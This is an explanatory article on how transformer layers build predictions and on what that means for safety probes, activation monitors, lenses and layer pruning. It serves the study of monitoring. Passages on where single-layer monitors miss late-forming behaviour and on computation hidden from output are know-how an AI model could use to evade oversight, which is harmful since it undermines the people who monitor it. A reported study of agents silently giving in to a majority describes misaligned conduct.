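# How deeper language models spread computation across their layers, and what this means for monitoring them

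## How a transformer builds its output layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program then picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar stages called layers. A small model may have a dozen layers and a large one close to a hundred.

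Tools for monitoring or correcting a language model often use just one layer. A detector for harmful requests, for example, might read only the output of layer 20. Whether that is enough depends on how the model divides its work among its layers, and on whether that division changes as models get deeper. To follow the evidence on either question, readers need to know what a layer does.

### From prompt to prediction

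The example prompt here is "The Statue of Liberty is located in", and the steps follow the standard textbook account in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

First, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose it produces seven tokens here, one per word. Each token has an index number, which the model uses to look up a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. This row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that the model learned in training. Word order matters too, so the model also has to mark each token's position. The simplest way is to add a second learned vector, specific to that position, to the embedding.

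There are now seven vectors, and the last one, for "in", contains no information about a statue. A model with no layers would have to predict the next token from that vector alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that such a model can at best reproduce how often each token follows the current one. After "in", "the" would be a good guess. The information that makes "New" (as in New York) a better guess has to reach the last position as the vectors pass through the layers.

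Each layer works in two steps. For each position, the attention step computes a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it, with larger weights where the content matches better. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The feed-forward step (called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, in many papers) then processes each position separately, so only attention carries information between positions. The feed-forward step expands each position's vector into a larger set of units, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size.

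*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information, while feed-forward steps often transform it and retrieve facts. In the Statue of Liberty example, attention in early layers might combine "Statue" and "of" at the position of "Liberty". Feed-forward steps at that position might then add facts about the monument, including its location, and attention in a later layer might copy the location to the position of "in". A real model may well retrieve the location in several overlapping ways at once.

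After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. One run through all the layers, here from seven tokens to a probability for "New", is called a forward pass. If the program that runs the model picks "New", it adds that token to the prompt, and the next forward pass can produce "York".

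### The residual stream

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each token position the residual stream, and they describe layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it, terms that have stuck. In symbols, let $h_0$ be the embedding and $h_\ell$ the state of the stream after layer $\ell$. The update is two additions:

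$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_\ell))$$

The first line adds the attention output and the second adds the feed-forward output. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Engineers call this design "pre-norm" because Norm comes before each step and leaves the stream unchanged. Most current models use it, including the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models examined in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025).

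Write $a_\ell$ for the attention output of layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for its feed-forward output. Their sum is what Csordás and colleagues call the layer's contribution, and it equals the difference between the stream after the layer and the stream before it, $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$. Start at the embedding, add the contributions one by one up to the last layer $L$, and the final state comes out as

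$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The vector from which the model predicts "New" is the embedding of "in" plus everything that the layers have added at that position. Because the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the logits split in the same way. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses a token's logit as a sum of one term from the embedding, one from each attention step and one from each feed-forward step. Researchers can then measure how much a given layer, such as layer 17, directly raised the score of "New". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the sum as a starting point for finding the components behind a prediction. The same arithmetic lets researchers apply the unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer, which is the idea behind the logit lens and its corrected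 version, the tuned lens.

The formula for the logits leaves out the final normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on all the contributions together. That number is fixed for any one input, so the shares stay in proportion, as Barez and colleagues explain, but it differs from input to input. More importantly, the contributions add up but are not independent. Layer 18 computes its output from a stream that already includes the output of layer 17, so removing layer 17 can also change the contributions of layer 18 and all later layers. The direct term for layer 17 therefore captures only part of what that layer does.

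A later layer can strengthen, erase or use what an earlier layer wrote to the stream. For example, if one direction stands for New York and an early layer has written 3 units along it, a later layer can add another unit to strengthen the signal or write −3 units to erase it. It can also compute something new from the signal, such as that the city is American, and write the result along a different direction. If no layer changes the 3 units, they stay in the stream to the end. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads specialise in erasing, possibly to free up space.

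Space in the stream is limited because the layers that write to it have many more units than it has dimensions. A feed-forward step typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so their signals have to overlap.

Csordás and colleagues distinguish writing, strengthening and erasing by measuring the angle between a layer's contribution and the stream it joins. A contribution at right angles to the stream counts as writing new material, one in the same direction as strengthening, and one in the opposite direction as erasing. They acknowledge that this measure is coarse. Overlapping signals blur the categories, and when a layer erases one thing and writes another in the same step, the new material does not show up.

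### Depth and relative depth

A model's depth is its number of layers. In Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) has 28 layers, the 14-billion version has 48 and the 32-billion version has 64 (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*). Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, has 80. More parameters do not always mean more layers. The 1.5-billion version of Qwen2.5 also has 28, because the extra parameters in the 7-billion version went into making each layer bigger. A small model and a large one may therefore differ in the width of their layers but have the same depth.

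A model's depth limits how many steps it can take one after another in a single forward pass, because each layer passes its results only to later layers. At a given token position, a computation that depends on the result of layer 40 can happen only in layer 41 or later. After the last layer, the model has to produce a token, and it can then continue from that token in a new pass.

Layer numbers are hard to compare across models of different depth, so researchers often use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 14 of 28 and layer 32 of 64 both have a relative depth of 0.5, but they don't necessarily do the same job. Relative depth also differs from effective depth, which is the layer at which a model shifts from building features to refining its output, according to some chosen measure.

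### Probes, monitors and edits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass. To build one for harmful requests, they run labeled requests through the model, save the state of the stream at some layer and fit a classifier to the saved vectors. The most common kind, the linear probe, computes the score $w \cdot h_\ell + b$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant. People usually pick one layer because it keeps the probe small and easy to train. One probe in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) takes the last token's state at one chosen layer and has 3,584 weights for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their alternative, which takes in all layers, has 100,352, 28 times as many. An accurate probe shows that the information can be recovered from that layer, but not that the model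 uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that the information may be left over from earlier processing and that no later layer may use it.

Researchers often compare probes by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Wu and Wei use the error, 1 minus the AUROC, because an increase in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 looks trivial but halves the error.

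A monitor is any system that watches a model in use and raises an alarm. Some monitors read only the model's input and output text, while others also read its internal activations. The simplest way to build the second kind is to set a threshold for a probe and raise an alarm whenever its score exceeds it. Barez and colleagues list other designs, such as systems that flag activations unlike those of normal operation. A probe on one layer is fast and adds almost no computation, even when run on every message, because the model already computes the activations and the probe only takes a weighted sum of them. However, a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than true ones at its chosen threshold. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful messages while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Its AUROC would normally be around 0.95 or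 higher, but in a million messages it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

An edit is a change to a model's weights or activations meant to alter one fact or behaviour. Weight edits are permanent. A well-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which could be used to make a model place the Statue of Liberty in Paris. According to Barez and colleagues, ROME first adds noise to the prompt's embeddings so that the model loses the answer. It then restores the original activations of one feed-forward step at a time, identifies the layer that does most to recover the answer, and changes one weight matrix in that layer. Activation edits last only as long as someone applies them. The usual form is the steering vector. Researchers run pairs of contrasting examples through the model, take the average difference between their states at a chosen layer, and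 add that difference to the stream at the same layer while the model generates text. The argument for editing one layer is that if a fact or tendency has a main location, changing only that location should do the least damage to the rest of the model.

### One layer against many

Whether that condition holds may depend on the model's depth. If a behaviour arises from small contributions by many layers, how much of it can a tool that reads or changes only one layer still detect or alter?

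Reading a model at one layer may differ from changing it there, because a probe normally reads the sum of everything written to the stream so far, while a weight edit changes only what that layer adds. In a made-up example, each of 64 layers adds 1 unit along some direction, and a behaviour appears whenever the final total is above 50. A probe after layer 32 has 32 units to detect, but an edit that removes layer 32's contribution still leaves a total of 63, so the behaviour continues. In a 28-layer model with the same total, each layer would add about 2.3 units, so the same edit would remove more than twice as much and still fail. A steering vector, like a probe, acts on the accumulated state. Subtracting 32 units after layer 32 of the 64-layer model leaves a final total of 32, which is below the threshold, so the behaviour doesn't appear.

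Real models are more complicated than this example. When the stream changes, later layers respond to the change and may add more or less than they would have otherwise. The 32 units share a vector with all the other information in the stream, so a probe may not detect them. Layers may also write in different directions, and then their contributions don't add up to a single signal that a linear probe can find. And a probe after layer 32 reads nothing that layers 33 to 64 write, so it could completely miss a behaviour that forms late.

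## Reading the prediction at intermediate layers

A probe at a middle layer misses whatever forms in later layers, so anyone placing one needs to know which layer a prediction forms at. The direct way to find out is to decode the residual stream at an intermediate layer into words, as if the model had to answer at that point. Researchers do this with tools called lenses. The two standard ones, the logit lens and the tuned lens, can give very different readings of the same layer.

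### The logit lens

The final state of the stream is the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero and treats what remains as if it were the final state, applying the usual normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

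A softmax then gives every token a probability. The method needs no training, only access to the model's weights.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, using a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The intermediate predictions mostly made sense and gradually approached the final one. After "GPT-3, an aut", for instance, the lens showed "oreceptor" at earlier layers and "oregressive" at later ones. Nostalgebraist concluded that the model has a "pretty good guess" by somewhere in the middle layers, and that the remaining layers refine it.

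It is not obvious why this works, since a model could store its half-finished predictions in any format and convert them at the last layer. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 might not do this. First, each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the format alone is the easiest thing to learn. Second, developers usually train transformers with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights and so favors many small changes over one big one. Ten changes of size 0.1 have a sum of squares of 0.1, while a single change of size 1 has a sum of squares of 1. If this is right, training pushes a model to spread its work over all its layers, and a deeper model would do less of the work in each one. But nostalgebraist offered this as a plausible story, not a result, and noticed an observation that didn't fit. If the stream changes bit by bit, the early layers should still resemble the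 input, but in GPT-2 they almost never did.

### Where the logit lens fails

The method did not work well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no plausible predictions at many layers of GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, three open models released after GPT-2. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token. On the Statue of Liberty prompt, that would mean predicting that "in" follows "in".

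A possible cause is that some models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. If the stream has hardly changed since the embedding, multiplying by that matrix gives back the input token. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) gives this explanation for Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer but has the same kind of residual stream. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both.

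Even where the logit lens gives sensible words, it is biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a large body of text and compared it with the average that the model's final layer gives. An unbiased lens would match on every token. To measure the mismatch they used the KL divergence, which for a final distribution $p$ and a lens distribution $q$ is

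$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

with the sum running over all tokens $v$. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias came to 4 or 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest models they used from the Pythia family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

A bias of that size makes it hard to interpret the sequence of lens outputs as the model revising its prediction. If the lens gives a token too little probability at layer 10 on nearly every prompt, the rise in that probability by the last layer is predictable in advance and doesn't depend on the prompt.

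The derivation treats the later layers' contribution as zero, but that contribution may be far from zero on average. The unembedding then gets a vector unlike any it received in training. The format of the stream also changes across layers. Belrose and colleagues compared how the numbers in the stream vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B and found that the patterns diverge as the layers get further apart, often with a sharp change at the end.

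### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems. In place of zero it adds a learned constant $b_\ell$, which stands in for what the later layers contribute on average. Before that, it multiplies the state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which converts the format of layer $\ell$ into the format of the last one:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

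Each layer has its own affine map, which multiplies by a matrix $A_\ell$ and then adds a constant $b_\ell$. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution at that layer. The lens therefore learns to match the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

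Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens is much less biased than the logit lens and predicts text better at every depth. A map they trained for one layer also worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers. This is mildly good news for single-layer tools because it suggests that the format changes slowly from layer to layer and that the exact choice of layer may not matter much.

### An example with three tokens

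Suppose the vocabulary has only "New", "the" and "Paris", the stream has two dimensions, and there is no normalisation. The unembedding sets the score of "New" to the first number in the stream, the score of "the" to the second, and the score of "Paris" to the negative of the first. After the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the stream at some middle layer is $(0, 2)$.

The logit lens reads this directly. It gives "New" and "Paris" a logit of 0 each and "the" a logit of 2, so "the" is the top prediction, with a probability of 79%.

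Now suppose that later layers usually move whatever is in the second dimension to the first, and that they also add 1 to the second because "the" is such a common word. A tuned lens that has learned this has

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and turns $(0, 2)$ into $(2, 1)$. The logits become 2, 1 and −2, which puts "New" first.

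| Token | Model's final output | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 70% | 11% | 72% |
| the | 28% | 79% | 27% |
| Paris | 2% | 11% | 1% |

The tuned lens matches the final output much more closely than the logit lens does, with a KL divergence of 0.003 bits compared with 1.44 bits. Developers train the tuned lens to minimize this divergence.

The tuned lens's output may not reflect what the middle layer has computed. That layer may have already computed "New York" and stored it in a different format, in which case the lens has translated it correctly. But the 2 may have meant only "American landmark", with later layers retrieving the city. If most American landmarks in the training text led to "New", the lens would still learn exactly the same map, and it would show an answer that the model had not yet computed.

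### Early guesses and later corrections

The fullest study of how predictions change with depth, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), uses the tuned lens throughout. It covers GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and describes its findings as "guess, then refine".

They first sorted each model's vocabulary into four groups by how often tokens occur in English Wikipedia. The first group held the ten most common tokens, which made up about a quarter of the text. The second held the next 90, the third held the next 900, and the fourth held the rest. Then they gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded which group the top token belonged to at each layer.

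In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer came from the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% at the final layer. About 80% of those early guesses had changed by the final layer. Tokens from the rarest group made up about a tenth of early top guesses, and those that appeared at the first layer almost never remained the top guess. The other models followed a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues reason that the early layers have gathered little context, and that without context the safest guess is a common word.

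Gupta and colleagues also looked at tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt included four solved examples. The valid answers (the letters A to D for MMLU) usually rose to the top of the ranking within the first half of the layers, and their order then kept changing through the later layers. They call these phases option-collection and option-reasoning, although "option choice" would be a more cautious name for the second, since a changing order does not show reasoning. In the sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

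They also checked this result with activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question, saved the residual stream at the last position before the answer, and copied it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The change came at about the layer where option-collection ended according to the tuned lens.

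The match also held for GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B but failed for Llama3-8B, the newest of the four models, where the lens put the transition too late. The lens's rule required every valid option to be at the top. But on the sentiment task "Neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top tokens, and on MMLU one of the letters sometimes appeared in lower case, so the rule was met only after the transition had in effect taken place.

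Facts with multi-token answers showed a different pattern, with later tokens typically needing fewer layers than the first. In one of the paper's examples, the answer to the Statue of Liberty prompt is "New York City", and "York" is easy to predict once "New" is in the text. For three-token answers in the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, the first token typically became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. One-token answers appeared around layer 15, much earlier than the first token of a longer answer. That difference may be due more to the questions than to answer length, because it disappeared when Gupta and colleagues looked at wrong answers. Later tokens in wrong answers still tended to need fewer layers than the first.

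Word type also mattered. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the ranking around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it around layer 20. Some of this gap must be coincidence. If common words lead the ranking at the first layer whatever the prompt, the ranking will already be correct there whenever the next word happens to be "the". Gupta and colleagues partly account for this by also recording the last time a token enters the top ranks, and the order of the word types stays the same.

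They also ran what they call early-exit experiments, counting how often the top token at an intermediate layer matched the final output. At layer 10, function words and punctuation matched almost twice as often as content words. These experiments are weaker evidence than the patching because they decode the intermediate layers with the same tuned lens.

The four models have between 32 and 48 layers and differ in many ways besides depth. The study therefore shows how predictions change across the layers of a given model, but not whether a model with twice as many layers would form them at the same relative depth.

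### Common words and the constant term

A less interesting explanation is that the early guesses come from the lens rather than the model. A tuned lens is trained to minimise its loss, and when it can extract nothing useful from a layer, the best way to do that is to predict common words. In the three-token example, a state of $(0, 0)$ contains nothing about the prompt, yet the constant $b$ alone gives "the" a probability of 58%. Gupta and colleagues argue that common words are the model's safest guess without context, and the same argument applies to the lens.

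They tested for this problem by retraining the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, which is real evidence against a simple training artefact. Their other arguments are less persuasive. They show that each token's average probability under the tuned lens matches the model's final average, but training on KL divergence would tend to produce that match anyway. They also point out that common words dominate only in early layers, although the training is the same for every layer. A lens that falls back on common words would produce the same pattern, because it would need the fallback only where the stream contains little information about the final prediction.

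The logit lens shows the reverse pattern, with rare tokens ranked highest in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's inability to decode those layers, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) makes this worry more serious. It compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ had almost no effect, and removing the constant $b_\ell$ almost eliminated the difference from the logit lens. The tuned lens's advantage in those layers therefore came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt.

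The safer reading of the 75% figure is that the first layer contains little that an affine map can turn into a prediction. It is harder to show that the model itself has made a guess at that point. Two facts weaken the case for this reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a very different model from Pythia-6.9B, and a lens that ignored the input completely could not have produced the rare tokens that Gupta and colleagues saw at the first layer.

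### Lenses that skip steps

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether answers appear too early. They used prompts that require the model to work out an intermediate step found in neither the question nor the answer. In one prompt, the hidden step was "Mars" and the final answer was "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up the stack. The logit lens did show "Mars" before "red", but only in the upper layers, and it gave meaningless fragments below about 58%.

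Their own tool, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". It replaces the learned map with a measured one. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the stream would change the final state at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 pieces of text. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$, and the lens reads

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U$$

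Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the logit lens. Averaging matters because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes, the effect of a change depends on the prompt and the position.

Across six sets of prompts with known hidden steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the steps most reliably and the tuned lens least. In two of the sets, which involved positions where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens found almost nothing. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's actual next token at every depth, while the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. A lens that is good at predicting the output is thus a poor choice for detecting a model's unstated reasoning, and the quality metrics in the original tuned lens paper mostly measure prediction.

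Anthropic researchers developed the Jacobian lens, and not everyone has reproduced its advantage over the logit lens. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure on GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens was introduced. GPT-2 is far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and unusually easy for the logit lens to read, so both results may be right.

### Tests on newer models

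Several groups in 2026 used the logit lens on recent open-weight models, often with a second method as a check. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses it on models that write out a chain of thought, to test at each step whether the model already favours the correct answer. It checks the results with Patchscopes, which copies an internal state into a different prompt and has the model describe its content in words. At the middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens missed it.

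So when the logit lens shows an answer in these models, the answer is probably there, but when it shows none, that is only weak evidence that the answer is absent. The same paper reports that a tuned lens agreed with the logit lens in at least 99.2% of cases, and treats this as evidence that the logit lens has no systematic bias. That conclusion seems too strong, because both lenses end in the same unembedding matrix, and the quarter of cases that only Patchscopes caught suggests that they could miss the same answers.

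Probes on reasoning models give another reason to distrust blank readings. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that in distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, probes could often decode the final answer early in the chain of thought. In the 14-billion-parameter version, though, only a few of the probes succeeded. According to the paper, the likely cause is unstable training of the probes, not a difference between the layers.

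*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applies the logit lens to DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, and finds intermediate values in sums that the model works out while the text contains only dots. Because this analysis used a compressed 4-bit version of the model, the paper repeats it at the model's native precision and finds the same pattern across layers and positions. It also fits a Jacobian lens as a cross-check.

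### What a trajectory keeps and loses

A lens reduces a state of several thousand numbers to scores for tokens, and researchers then often look at only a few of those tokens. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information this discards. They showed pictures to three open models that accept images and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture, either from the full state at the best layer or from a tuned-lens trajectory, which consists of the scores of chosen tokens at every layer.

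The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with linear probes, show the pattern:

| What the probe reads | Colour of the object asked about (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) | Person in a photo, when the question is about something else (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Full state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Trajectory of all forms of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
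| Trajectory of two tokens | 0.62 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Final logits of two tokens | 0.14 | 1.78 | 0.50 |

With about a dozen tokens, the trajectory kept nearly all the information the probes could find in the full state. With two tokens, it lost a good deal, especially about objects the question did not mention. Some of that loss comes from the probe, since a small neural network that used the order of the layers identified the person with 90% accuracy from the same two tokens.

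A tuned-lens trajectory may therefore hold much more information than someone would notice from its top token, but it requires a trained map for every layer, which reading a single layer does not. In a test by Belrose and colleagues, reading one layer in full was at least as useful as reading a summary of every layer for detecting prompt injections, hidden instructions that tell a model to ignore its task. A detector using tuned-lens trajectories from all layers of Pythia 12B was perfect or nearly so on five of nine multiple-choice tasks. A simpler detector that used the full state at one middle layer matched it on those five and clearly beat it on two others, while the trajectory detector was clearly better on only one.

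### Decodable and used

A probe can find the number of background objects in the stream, even though that number makes no difference to whether there is a blue sphere. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can find information the model never uses, and this warning applies equally to lenses. They call both the logit lens and the tuned lens correlational, because neither one tests what the decoded tokens do in the model's computation.

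*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports a case in which the decoded content did not match the answer. It examines Qwen, Llama and Gemma models acting as agents in a group, and looks for an unstated "bridge", the intermediate fact that links a question to its answer. Agents that gave in to the majority still represented the bridge to their original answer. To correct for chance hits, the study subtracted how often the lens showed an unrelated control entity. Someone who read only the lens might wrongly conclude that the agent was about to give its original answer.

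To show that a model uses something, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens this way. They found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output, replaced the state's value along each one with its average, and measured the effect on the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that affected the lens most were generally the ones that affected the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens and a weak one on the model. However, some directions that barely affected the lens did affect the model, so the lens's output hardly reflected some of the information the model used.

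In a more specific test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction that a lens assigns to a hidden step for the direction it assigns to an alternative, then checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Swaps succeeded substantially more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with those of the logit and tuned lenses. This suggests that the logit and tuned lenses can be used to some extent to read hidden steps, but give poor directions for changing them.

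### When the answer appears and when the work was done

*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses the logit lens to rank the options of multiple-choice questions at every layer, and looks for the layer where a model commits to one. Such a layer may well exist, but the model could have worked out the answer in different layers from the one where that answer reaches the top of the ranking.

In the Statue of Liberty example, the model might retrieve the location at "Liberty", and attention might copy it to the position of "in" ten layers later. A lens at "in" would show "New" only after that copy. nostalgebraist found something similar in GPT-2 with a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the stream at the first "plasma" had preserved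 it unusually well. The late fall in KL divergence that Csordás and colleagues measured in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B has the same ambiguity.

Conversely, a model may settle on its next token early and go on computing something else. Some reasoning never leads to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively higher layers. In the last few layers, these gave way to "edly", the rest of the word, so the next-token prediction gave no sign that the model had done the calculation.

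## What removing layers shows

A crude way to test whether a model uses a layer, and so whether that layer needs monitoring, is to remove it and see what gets worse. Engineers already remove layers to make models smaller and faster, which they call layer pruning. Early results, mostly from multiple-choice exams, suggested that some models could lose up to half their layers with little drop in performance, but pruned models do much worse when they have to write out a solution.

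### How layer pruning works

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so removing a layer that adds little compared with what is already there should have little effect. Pruning methods therefore start by scoring how much each layer changes the stream.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, score a whole block of $n$ layers at once. They run sample texts through the model and take the stream at the last token before the block, $u$, and after it, $v$. The distance between the two vectors is the angle $\theta$ between them as a fraction of a half turn:

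$$\text{distance} = \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers average this distance over many texts, delete the block of layers with the smallest average, and connect the layers on either side of the gap.

The layer above the gap now receives vectors unlike those it received in training. A short round of retraining on ordinary web text, which Gromov and colleagues call healing, can repair some of the mismatch. They used QLoRA, a low-memory method that compresses the weights to 4 bits each and trains only small matrices added to them.

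Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately. Their Block Influence is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{\ell-1} \cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\right]$$

They then delete the layers with the lowest scores, wherever these are in the stack, and in their main experiments they do not retrain.

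Suppose the stream has two dimensions and its state is $(10, 0)$. A layer adds $(0, 1)$, which makes it $(10, 1)$. The cosine similarity is $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$, so the Block Influence is 0.005 and the angular distance is 0.03. If the stream had started at $(2, 0)$, the same addition would have given a Block Influence of 0.11 and an angular distance of 0.15. The layer adds the same vector in both cases, but its Block Influence is about 20 times lower when the stream's state is longer.

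This lowers the scores of later layers most. Men and colleagues show that in a newly initialised pre-norm model, the length of the stream grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while each layer's output stays about the same size. Later layers therefore get low scores even before training, and trained models show a similar pattern. The scores also don't measure how the model uses a contribution. In the example, the layer with a Block Influence of 0.005 supplied everything the stream holds along its second dimension, so the layer is indispensable if the answer depends on that dimension.

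### Exam scores and the last layer

Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models from 2023, with between 32 and 80 layers, and tested them mainly on MMLU. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed almost flat and then dropped suddenly to 25%, the score for guessing among four options. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family (roughly 40 of the 80 layers in Llama 2 70B), 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models.

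Retraining improved the exam scores only modestly, but it greatly improved next-token prediction. Without retraining, the models' prediction loss jumped at about the point where their exam scores collapsed, but with it the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even past that point. Retraining also made the choice of layers less important. Removing the deepest layers, except the last, worked badly at first but nearly as well as the angular method after retraining. Gromov and colleagues conclude that retraining repairs the join and does not teach the model anything new.

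Llama 2 70B began to lose accuracy as soon as the researchers removed any layers on two other tests: GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. They suggest that deeper layers may matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge. Despite the paper's title, they did not conclude that these layers are useless.

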